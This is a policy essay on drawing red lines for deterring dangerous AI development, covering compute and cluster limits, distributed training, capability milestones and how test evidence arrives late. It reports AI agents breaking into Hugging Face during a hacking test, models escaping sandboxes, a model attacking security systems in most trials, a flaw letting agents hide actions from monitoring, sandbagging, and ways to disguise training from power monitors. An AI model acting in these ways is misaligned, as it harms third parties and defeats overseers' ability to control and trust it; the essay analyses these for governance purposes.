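MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, avoids the problem of commercial growth by covering almost every cluster. Each member would have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared site that inspectors can visit. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them remotely. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits a second connect them, or if their owners have networked them to work together.

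The limit is meant to back up the treaty's ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen chips at 4 × 10^14 operations a second each perform 6.4 × 10^15 between them, so they would need

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years. The treaty's drafters get two years, because they assume that the chips work with 8-bit numbers, which doubles their speed, and reach 50% utilisation instead of 40%. Either way a developer with an unregistered cluster would wait a long time for a model that the best American companies could train in hours.

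Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so hobbyists would be unlikely to exceed the limit by accident. The drafters would have preferred a lower limit but thought it would be harder to enforce. Their view of how easily governments could find clusters of each size appears below, along with how long each cluster would take at the same speed per chip.

| Cluster (H100s) | How easily governments could find it, according to MIRI's researchers | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
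|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | Difficult below this size | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | 5 years | 500 years |

The last column gives the best argument for a limit somewhere in the thousands. If only runs of 10^26 FLOP or more were dangerous, the clusters that intelligence agencies might miss would take years to complete one. But better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues point out that if it falls by a factor of three each year, so does the size of cluster that inspectors must watch. Starting from 16 chips, the equivalent limit would be about five after a year and less than one after three, at which point governments would have to monitor home computers.

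A state acting alone could hardly use the 16-chip limit, because satellites can reliably spot only sites some 600 times larger. To find small clusters, the drafters rely on the host government to require reports, search sales records, interview data-centre technicians and send police after smuggled chips, while foreign inspectors observe. They concede that a government might undermine its own search. They consider one alternative in which sites above 100,000 chips are registered within ten days and those above 10,000 in the following 30. This would match what foreign intelligence can check, but could give states time to hide the rest.

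Registration would make a threat easier to carry out, though. The drafters want chips in known places partly because they would be easier to disable there, and they expect this to discourage governments from rushing to build superintelligence. A government that doubted the promise to leave registered sites alone would see the registry as a list of targets, much as Iran came to see its inspection reports.

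### Moving the line back to chip factories

David Abecassis, one of the treaty's drafters, argues more broadly for early thresholds in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He sets three conditions for a workable red line: a state cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing it, the deterring state can monitor it, and both sides understand it. He thinks MAIM's line at fully automated AI research does badly on all three. It sits at the last point when anyone could react, and it leaves almost no distance between acceptable uses, such as software that writes software, and a decisive advantage. MAIM's proponents also hope that the threat of sabotage will win them inspections, which Abecassis finds circular because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

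His remedy is to deter the build-up to advanced AI by drawing red lines at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Both leave physical traces, and a deterring state could act long before anybody was close to superintelligence. He acknowledges that such lines would delay some of the benefits of AI. A line tight enough to work would do more harm than that, since it would restrain an industry on which large parts of both economies now depend, over a danger that might be years away.

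Chip manufacture meets the monitoring condition better than anything else on the list. Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, and a Chinese effort to replace them depends on a few scarce components, including the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. In 2026 Nvidia has access to about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, according to Epoch AI, and the gap should narrow to a factor of 11 by 2028. Even if Huawei then smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. A government trying to keep China below a certain number of chips can therefore target a measurable bottleneck, as the United States already does through export controls, without threatening to attack anything.

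Drawing a red line at chip manufacture would be much more dangerous for Beijing. The factories that supply American data centres are largely in Taiwan, so a Chinese red line there would threaten the island, and Washington would see it as part of the older dispute over who governs Taiwan. The factories also make chips for uses other than AI, and the treaty's drafters admit that no clear line separates the two kinds.

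A halt to manufacture would also leave companies with the chips they already own. The stock counted in January was ten times the present capacity of Colossus 2. Scher and colleagues raise this objection to their own plan, which allows existing chips to survive. A government that abandoned the treaty, they write, might race to superintelligence before others could stop it. They say rebuilding might take a decade or more if the world dismantled both the chips and the factories. They chose the more permissive version because they thought it had a better chance politically. A deterrent threat to make a rival dismantle everything would be even less likely to succeed than a treaty requiring it.

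### One model on many sites

Limits on site size are based on the assumption that training a large model requires a large site. Ordinary training does require one, because chips exchange results after each training step and connections between cities are too slow for this. Distributed training reduces the traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data for many steps. The sites then exchange only the overall changes, average them, and continue from the same updated model.

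Sites that synchronize less often spend much less time waiting. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up about 20 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which a connection of one gigabit a second can send in 160 seconds. Sites that did this after every step would spend nearly all their time waiting, while sites that did it every 38 minutes would lose about 7% of their time. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives 38 minutes as the interval for INTELLECT-1, a model that a startup trained over the internet in 2024.

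Training runs spread over many sites have so far been small. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Training a model of that size with one pass over a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is a fiftieth of what DeepSeek-V3 took and less than a thousandth of 10^26. The startups showed that the method works over long distances, but a frontier model has far more parameters to send and keep consistent.

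Distributed training also wastes some computing. Copies of the model that train apart drift in different directions, and averaging them cancels part of what each has learned. Faster sites may also have to wait for slower ones. If the combined loss were 30%, two half-sized sites would take about 1.4 times as long as one full-sized site. A company would rather avoid that delay, but a government that expected an attack on its largest site might accept it.

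Researchers who study AI regulation expect the method to make monitoring much harder. Ansari thinks that, with infrequent synchronisation, each site can look like one doing ordinary computing, which defeats any system that searches for concentrated power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the most sceptical view in the literature, that within a decade governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training runs. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes a more distant possibility, that networks of small participants could train capable models on consumer machines, but only if developers can break the work into pieces that such machines can handle. These are extrapolations from small runs, and none establishes that developers could train a frontier model this way at an acceptable cost.

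Governments could look for a distributed run in several ways. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) tests the 16-chip limit, which it calls the most restrictive proposal in the literature, against an authority that monitors internet traffic, electricity and water use, and satellite and thermal images, and inspects suspicious buildings. Most of these methods work best within a government's own borders. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* adds that if a developer divided a run among several cloud companies, each would see only its own part, so the companies would have to share information. A government cannot order cloud companies in a rival country to share it.

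Spreading training over many sites matters more when the compute limit is low. Ten groups of 16 chips, pooled without loss, would reach the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in six months, while a single group would need five years. MIRI's drafters anticipated this, so their definition of a cluster covers chips networked to work together and also caps memory, but inspectors would still have to discover the connection. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, groups of 16 are much less of a threat. Reaching it within a year would take about 5,000 groups, or roughly 80,000 chips, and a project of that size would leave a trail of purchases and employees.

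A limit set at a very large site size is easier to get around, because the developer needs only two or three sites below it. In June, Epoch AI listed OpenAI and Microsoft as the users of both Fairwater sites, in Atlanta and Wisconsin. The two sites together already had over a million H100-equivalents, but neither did alone. In Altman's terms, a limit of a million per site is incomplete. The deterring state could instead count all the chips one developer uses, but it would need to know which developer rents which chips, and Epoch AI says these arrangements are often secret.

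Spreading training over many sites also makes the threat of attack weaker. When every site holds a copy of the model, a developer that loses one site loses its chips and most recent work, but the other sites can carry on. Abecassis already doubted that sabotage could do more than slow a project, because it would have to reach enough hardware of different makes, in different buildings and under different operators. In the war games he had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but espionage, cyberattacks and strikes never halted development. He admits that the sample is small, and the players were not risking a real war.

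## Capability milestones as the red line

Governments care about training compute and clusters because of what the finished models might do. A capability milestone limits this directly by setting a threshold for what a model can do. Unlike a limit on training compute, a rule against models that can break into well-defended computer networks unaided would forbid much the same thing in 2030 as in 2026. It would also apply whether the developer used one huge training run, a hundred small updates or chips spread across ten cities.

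Some capabilities also differ in kind from what came before, and Schelling thought a tacit limit needed such a difference. "No AI that builds its successor without people" is closer to "no gas" than a computing threshold set at a power of ten is. But a capability can only be discovered by testing a model that already exists, at least in part. In 2026, AI companies reported passing or approaching milestones in AI research and cyberattack, two areas that worry strategists.

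### Intelligence recursion

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends intelligence recursion as the red line for MAIM. Intelligence recursion here means only fully autonomous AI research, not the AI-assisted research that companies do now. Critics had pointed out that American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart, which makes a decisive advantage for either country look unlikely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion could let the leader expand its research effort so much that a lead of months became insurmountable. People would also supervise AI research least during a recursion, so the risk of losing control would be higher, which would alarm the developer's allies as well as its rivals.

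They think the line is recognisable. They say disruption would "clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation by themselves. They call AGI a "vacuous" threshold that would not shape a rival's expectations, which counts against plans that depend on that threshold, such as Stokes's.

Abecassis, in his MIRI essay recommending earlier red lines, doubts that a red line at recursion would work even if everybody recognised it. Besides the thin margin, he worries that recursion might happen too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Developers also approach it gradually, because each new model speeds up AI researchers a little more than the last. This invites salami tactics, since no single improvement would seem to justify an attack.

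If the line is moved back to the abilities that make recursion possible, a developer that means to respect it could cross it by accident. Abilities tend to improve together, so a model that is the best yet at programming will probably be better at AI research too, whether or not its developer intended that. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a given skill, such as finding software flaws. Post-training can add abilities later, and so can better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

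Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, long enough for a rival to disrupt the process. (They attribute an estimate of days to weeks to Abecassis, but his essay gives no figure.) If the interval proves too short, they would use inspections and other transparency measures to support earlier lines with wider margins. They also expect that a threat tied to recursion would encourage a rival that races anyway to choose less risky methods.

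How much time a rival has depends on what it accepts as proof. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a sign of fully automated AI research is either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or several months of progress at five times the 2024 rate. At that rate, an advance that used to take 20 weeks takes four. If "several months" means three, a rival government that waited for the sustained speed-up would let the developer make about 15 months of progress at the old rate before it had proof. It would then have nine months to confirm its finding, issue a warning and act if superintelligence arrived a year after the speed-up began, and no time if superintelligence arrived after three months.

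The speed-up could also come before full autonomy. Suppose AI takes over a share s of the research and does it k times faster, while people do the rest at the old speed. If the tasks have to follow one another, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI does 26% of the work ten times faster, research speeds up by a factor of only 1.3. If it does 90%, the factor is 5.3. That is above the rate in OpenAI's definition, even though people still do a tenth of the original work. The formula leaves out the supply of chips, which limits how many experiments anyone can run, but it explains why, as The Decoder reports, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

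METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, raises the same objection in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, and people only chose the direction of research, progress could still speed up enormously. A rival could then truthfully deny having started a recursion, even though the deterring state faced most of what it feared from one.

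### What the laboratories reported in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does, using a scale from Epoch AI. At level 0 AI plays no part, and at level 3 it does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls Claude "leading", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5 it finds the problem, solves it and puts the solution into use with nobody involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March.

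Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories of varying breadth, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). One Claude model investigated how staff and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Because Anthropic chose the tasks and its own product graded them, a rival government could not treat the figure as an independent measurement, even if it is correct.

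Hendrycks once gave the example of a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. Anthropic already has a fleet that large, with about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer) at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August. Anthropic says it does not have full automation, and whether it has crossed the line depends on how much its human supervisors contribute. Researchers direct the agents, but software does most of the checking for misbehaviour. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. A company could stay on the right side of the line by keeping a person in charge of each project who approved whatever the agents proposed.

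OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal, set the previous autumn, of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was planning, and people still chose which results to pursue. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and expects overall progress to be slower than they suggest.

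Neither announcement would have crossed a red line at intelligence recursion, because both companies say that people still supervise the work. A rival that had drawn an earlier line would be in a harder position. If the line had been "AI leads some of the research", Anthropic would have crossed it in about February, when hardly anyone would have thought the change worth a confrontation. If the line had been half of the research, Anthropic would have gone from almost nothing to halfway to the line in six months. Half is a natural focal point, but the percentage depends on how the company divides its work into tasks, which the company can change.

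OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. A deterring state could use such a date to decide when to start worrying, but the people who set it have reasons to sound ambitious, and a company under threat could stop publishing its targets.

### OpenAI's cyber threshold

OpenAI reported a clearer crossing in cybersecurity. Its framework has two levels of danger, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes the existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, known as zero-day exploits, without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI will halt further development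 of any model that reaches Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High. On 7 August OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September the company said that Astra met the Critical threshold.

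OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the reasons. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it took over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file, and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

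This is much stronger evidence than anything published about recursion, but it still needed interpretation. The Critical level requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI's examples involve a browser and an operating system. Its plain-language summary also describes Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", which is looser than the framework's requirement of no human intervention. OpenAI may have other results that it did not publish, or may have relied on the second condition. An outsider could plausibly have disputed the declaration or argued that Astra had crossed the threshold earlier.

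The date of the crossing is also uncertain. Astra might have gained the ability before 7 August, and OpenAI attributes its change in position to further evidence and tests. A government with a red line at the Critical level would have had to choose between acting on "cannot rule out", at the risk of attacking a permitted project, and waiting 25 days for the company to reach a conclusion.

OpenAI found out what Astra could do by testing it. A threat cannot deter a developer from crossing a line if the developer learns only afterwards that it has done so, though the threat can still deter it from continuing or from building the next model. The threat may also deter testing, since a company that doesn't test its models has no results to report. The deterring state would do better to penalise continued work after a warning, because the developer can then choose whether to stop.

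OpenAI's threshold did not work as a prohibition either. The company delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened security and monitoring. On 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, and on 1 September it judged its safeguards good enough for a release with restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities. The framework is meant to let a company build a dangerous model once it is satisfied with its precautions, but a rival might fear the model most when it is securely under American control.

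When the restrictions applied to only one model, OpenAI's reinforcement learning computing for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the week after 7 August. Computing for other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. This makes Hendrycks and Khoja's hope that a threat would steer developers away from the riskiest projects look reasonable, though the evidence covers only one week at one company. Total research hardly fell, however, so a capability line would slow AI development much less than a limit on chips.

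### What a test can settle

Tests are better at ruling a capability out than at establishing it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. It runs an easy test that 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones would pass. Failing would lower the chance to 3%, but passing would raise it only to 28%. With a harder test that 95% of dangerous models but only 10% of harmless ones would pass, passing would raise the chance to 70%, which is still weak grounds for attacking a data centre.

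Easy tests stop providing reassurance once models improve enough to pass them. METR reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored so high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they could no longer measure the limits of its abilities. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on surveying 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the surrounding tools.

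METR found the survey weak. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so respondents who put the chance at 45% and at 1% would have given the same answer. Five of the 16 respondents first chose a higher answer. When Anthropic asked those five to clarify their answers, four agreed that the model fell short and one never directly answered the question. METR also doubts that people can judge how AI affects their own work, because its earlier experiments suggested that software developers are bad at it.

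METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based this on its own tests and on the lack of any credible report, months after the release, that the model had automated an important field of science. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR had seen unpublished documents and could question Anthropic's staff, so its caution suggests that a foreign government would learn little from a company's published findings. The review covers a model from when Anthropic's index was still around 1%, so it does not confirm the August figure. Anthropic also had the right to block the review's publication.

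METR's best evidence came from public release, and a deterring state would not have such evidence for a model still inside a laboratory. The state would also have to decide which version of the model to judge. Astra's published cyber scores come from a version with special access, because the ordinary version refuses many cyber requests. Such safeguards protect the public from criminals, but a government would assume that its rival could remove them.

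A model may also perform worse on purpose, which OpenAI's framework calls sandbagging and lists as a subject for research. Where the company cannot prevent it, the framework recommends assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. That rule is sensible for a company deciding how much security to buy, but a state that used it to decide when to strike would attack more innocent projects, raising q.

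Capability tests can themselves be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Harder tests of more capable models would need stronger isolation, and a rival that detected such a test might mistake it for preparation for an attack.

### Attempts to agree on milestones

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, tried to put milestones on a firmer footing. A tripwire here is a capability that obliges a developer to have precautions ready, and to delay its model if it does not. (It has nothing to do with the troops that deterrence theorists call a tripwire.) Holden Karnofsky looked for capabilities that might appear soon and could plausibly cause more than $100 billion in damage, or had a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion.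 He proposed six:

- advising a non-expert on making a chemical or biological weapon capable of mass destruction;
- raising a modest state weapons programme to the level of top experts;
- making professional persuasion far cheaper;
- raising a modest state's hackers to the level of the best intelligence services;
- finding valuable software flaws at a dramatically faster rate;
- automating AI research or dramatically accelerating it.

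Karnofsky complained that the companies' thresholds left too much room for interpretation. OpenAI's framework at the time referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and Google's to "significantly enabling" a non-expert. He suggested pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could run in practice. For cyberattack, hackers as skilled as those in a modest state programme would use the model to attack consenting organisations, then report the flaws they found. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous capability, but no better test would exist, so the developer should act as though the model had the capability.

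This is an improvement, because two governments are more likely to agree on what happened in an experiment than on what "significantly" means. Karnofsky's own tripwires still rely on the word "dramatically", for which he gives only illustrative figures. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, but his proposals would add to the company's obligations.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines was launched on 22 September 2025, with signatures from more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, and over 50 organisations. The signatories asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. By "red lines" they mean prohibitions that regulators would enforce, not threats by one state against another. Some would prohibit uses of AI, such as mass surveillance, and others would prohibit behaviour by AI systems, such as copying themselves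 without permission.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, says that the prohibitions need precise definitions. It recommends identifying what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. Its hard case is "power-seeking", for which one suggested definition is an action that leaves the AI system substantially more able to achieve its goals in future. Read literally, that would cover an agent that rented more chips to finish a job its user requested. The essay suggests that a ban on self-replication would be easier to define because it refers to identifiable actions.

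The essay also proposes that developers prove in advance that their systems will never cross a line, and admits that developers of today's language models probably could not. OpenAI's tests show why this is difficult. OpenAI gave its models a nearly impossible task and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. That is good evidence that Astra is better behaved, but it cannot prove that Astra would never attempt an attack elsewhere. Enforcing the requirement strictly would stop most AI development, which governments have shown little sign of wanting.

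The most relevant attempt to define such a red line for a threat between great powers is *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from several countries, including China. It starts from a red line that an international group of scientists proposed in 2024, under which no AI system should improve itself or another AI system without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues point out that nobody has established what counts as meaningful approval. After a two-day workshop with 20 participants, they proposed two thresholds of their own.

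The lower threshold is reached when AI has automated most of a laboratory's research, meaning that the laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by dismissing half of its engineers and researchers. The higher threshold is reached when AI agents could improve themselves to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little computing and only a handful of people. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. According to the paper, it is highly uncertain whether such rapid improvement is possible at all.

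The evidence from 2026 gives different answers depending on the definition.

| Proposed by | What counts as crossing | Had a company crossed it by September 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Khoja | A fleet of AIs builds the next generation with full autonomy | No, according to Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Scientists' statement, 2024 | AI improves AI without explicit human approval and assistance | No, unless routine approval does not count |
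| Karnofsky | AI does all the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speeds up progress compared with 2022–2024 | Not the first. The second depends on "dramatically" |
| Clymer and colleagues, lower threshold | Losing the AI agents would cost more productivity than losing half the researchers | Possibly, but nobody has published a test |
| Clymer and colleagues, higher threshold | AI could improve itself to catastrophic capabilities quickly, with little computing or human help | No public evidence of it |
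| OpenAI, High for self-improvement | Every researcher has the equivalent of a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Arguable |

The definitions that nobody had clearly met are mostly those closest to the danger, where a deterring state would have the least time to act. Other definitions might give an earlier warning, but two honest observers could disagree about whether they had been met. To find out whether it had reached the lower threshold in Clymer and colleagues' paper, a laboratory would have to stop using its AI agents for a while and measure the loss, and it has no reason to do that for a rival's benefit. The researchers call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action".

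## When a commercial training run crosses the line

AI companies train most of their large models to sell them. Between planning and release, one model can cross several of the thresholds discussed so far, each at a different time and sometimes without the company knowing.

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company owns a cluster of 400,000 H100-equivalents, about half the size of Microsoft's Atlanta site. It wants a better general model for its customers, most of whom write software, and plans a first training run of 100 days followed by post-training. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, the cluster performs about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP a day, so the first run will total about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

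### From plan to product

By the time the company plans this run, it has already crossed any limit on cluster size below 400,000 chips, because it connected that many perhaps a year earlier and for other work. Satellite analysts can estimate the size of the site, but only the company's managers and a few suppliers know about the plan. The plan includes a budget, a start date and target scores on programming tests, and the company may still shrink or cancel the run.

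When the run starts, the site's electricity use changes, because all the chips work and pause in step. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites Meta's experience with Llama 3.1, when power use across the data centre could jump by tens of megawatts in an instant. The local grid operator might notice, but a foreign government would need the operator's data or its own meter. The company could also easily hide the jump by adding servers gradually.

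The run passes 10^26 FLOP on day 8 and 10^27 on day 73, and nothing happens on either day. One day's computing adds 1.4% of the larger limit, so the model is about as good on day 73 as it was on day 72. The engineers could find when the run crossed the limit in their logs if they had a reason to look, but an outsider would have to guess from the size of the site and the start date. An outsider who wrongly assumed that half the chips were serving customers would estimate 7 × 10^26 FLOP for the whole run, well below the 10^27 limit.

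Suppose a rival destroys the cluster on day 73. Developers regularly save a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, so that they don't lose the whole run when a fault occurs. If the company keeps the latest copy somewhere else, it still has a model with 72% of its planned training, and it can finish the rest on other chips.

The company tests some checkpoints during training. Around day 50 its staff might find that the model is surprisingly good at spotting software flaws. Only a few people would see the score, and they would struggle to interpret it, because the model has not yet learned to use tools or work through long tasks. The model can fail a test at this stage and pass the same test two months later.

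Post-training teaches those habits, so the model probably becomes able to break into well-defended networks by itself during this stage. Post-training may need only part of the cluster, while the other chips serve customers. The company learns of the ability when it runs the right test and believes the result, which took OpenAI weeks with Astra.

Staff then start to use the model, often well before customers can. If the company lets the model develop its own successor without supervision, the company crosses a red line on intelligence recursion. This changes how people work but not the chips or the building, so a foreign government would probably need a source on the staff to find out. Everyone can test the model once it is released, but by then the company has copied the parameters to servers in many places.

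| Red line | When the example run crosses it | Who knows at that point | What an attack could still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters above 300,000 H100-equivalents | When the company connects the chips, before the run | The company, its suppliers, satellite analysts | The whole run, and all the site's permitted work |
| Training above 10^26 FLOP | Day 8 | The company, if it checks | 93% of the first run, and post-training |
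| Training above 10^27 FLOP | Day 73 | The company, if it checks | 28% of the first run, and post-training |
| Ability to break into well-defended networks unaided | Probably in post-training | Nobody until a test, then a few staff | Wider use and further training, if copies exist elsewhere |
| Intelligence recursion | Internal use | Staff | Some of the work on the next model |

A red line early in this sequence would threaten a lot of harmless business, but by the later stages the rival would already have the model. An attack then might still be worthwhile if the deterring state feared the model's successor more than the model itself.

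### How late the news arrives

A threat against a government works best if the government knows what its companies are doing. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, as Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an article on the safety channel that Washington and Beijing are planning. The main federal testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, about a sixth of its British counterpart's. China's government has broad powers over technology companies but divides their supervision among several agencies. If Beijing complained that an American training run had crossed a line, Washington might be hearing of it for the first time.

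Outsiders also depend on companies to announce when large runs stop and start. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after another model gained limited internet access in September. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the company resumed on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October. A rival relying on OpenAI's statements would have learned of the restart three weeks late.

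Sometimes the company finds out late too. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026 while taking a hacking test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's technical report on the incident. This was a test, not a training run, but it shows how long a leading developer can take to learn what its models have done. For a week after the attack ended, OpenAI could not have given a foreign government a correct answer about it.

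OpenAI has since reviewed its models' activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. The Straits Times also reports that a pilot review by the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions out of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not checked the fixes.

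If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing might have traced the attack to American computers before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. In September, the two governments discussed an emergency system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, but VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) says it was still not operating in mid-November.

A deterring state would therefore want to see inside its rival's projects. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that mutual threats of sabotage are stable only while states can see a great deal of each other's work. This requires security strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let a rival government watch the project and sabotage it. They think visibility is probably high now because frontier training needs many thousands of chips. But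 a government that knows where the chips are may not know what they are being used for.

### Why a forbidden run looks like a permitted one

A developer would train a forbidden model in the same building as a permitted one, with the same chips and engineers and much the same software. The runs may differ in length, training data and the finished model's abilities, but only the length has much chance of being detectable from outside the building. Unlike uranium enriched to 90%, which suggests weapons, a long training run suggests a commercial product.

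General models also gain dangerous skills that nobody aimed for. The company in the example rewards its model for finding and repairing software faults because customers will pay for that. A model that can find a fault may also be able to exploit it. OpenAI built Astra as a general commercial product, and it still reached the company's highest level of cyber danger. A rival state could be right to fear a model that its developer truthfully describes as a programming assistant.

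Evidence about intentions is therefore less useful than it would be for a weapons programme. A spy who read the company's plans, emails and budgets would correctly conclude that the project was commercial. Test results would be more informative, if the company had run the tests.

### Telling training from customer service

Even if outsiders cannot recognise a dangerous run, they might be able to tell whether a site is training a model or only running finished ones for customers. Researchers have tried to do this with power readings, network traffic and the records of cloud companies.

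Power readings are the most developed method. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second. They use roughly 30% less power during the exchange, so a meter on the building's supply would record a regular beat. Customers' requests arrive irregularly, so they produce no steady beat. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows the beat as it speeds up and slows down. From five minutes of readings, it caught at least 96% of the runs that nobody had tried to hide, with false alarms in 1% of cases without a large run.

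A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so at that rate a site that only served customers would set off about three false alarms a day. Combining a whole day's readings cut false alarms to about 0.1%. Of the eight disguises tested, the most effective varied the amount of work in each training step. It hid the beat in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but the detector still caught 87% of such runs within a day. In a small experiment, this disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train an equally good model.

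All the power readings were simulated, because the owners of large data centres keep their measurements private. Some ordinary services might also produce a beat, such as a group of servers that only reads customers' prompts. Batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the beat without slowing the training, and a data centre might install them anyway to protect the grid.

The most serious limitation for a red line on training compute is that the detector finds training of any size, so any small runs a site may lawfully carry out also produce a beat. Kimpson and colleagues say that working out a run's size would require measuring total energy use, which gives only a weak bound on the computing done by an operator who wants to mislead.

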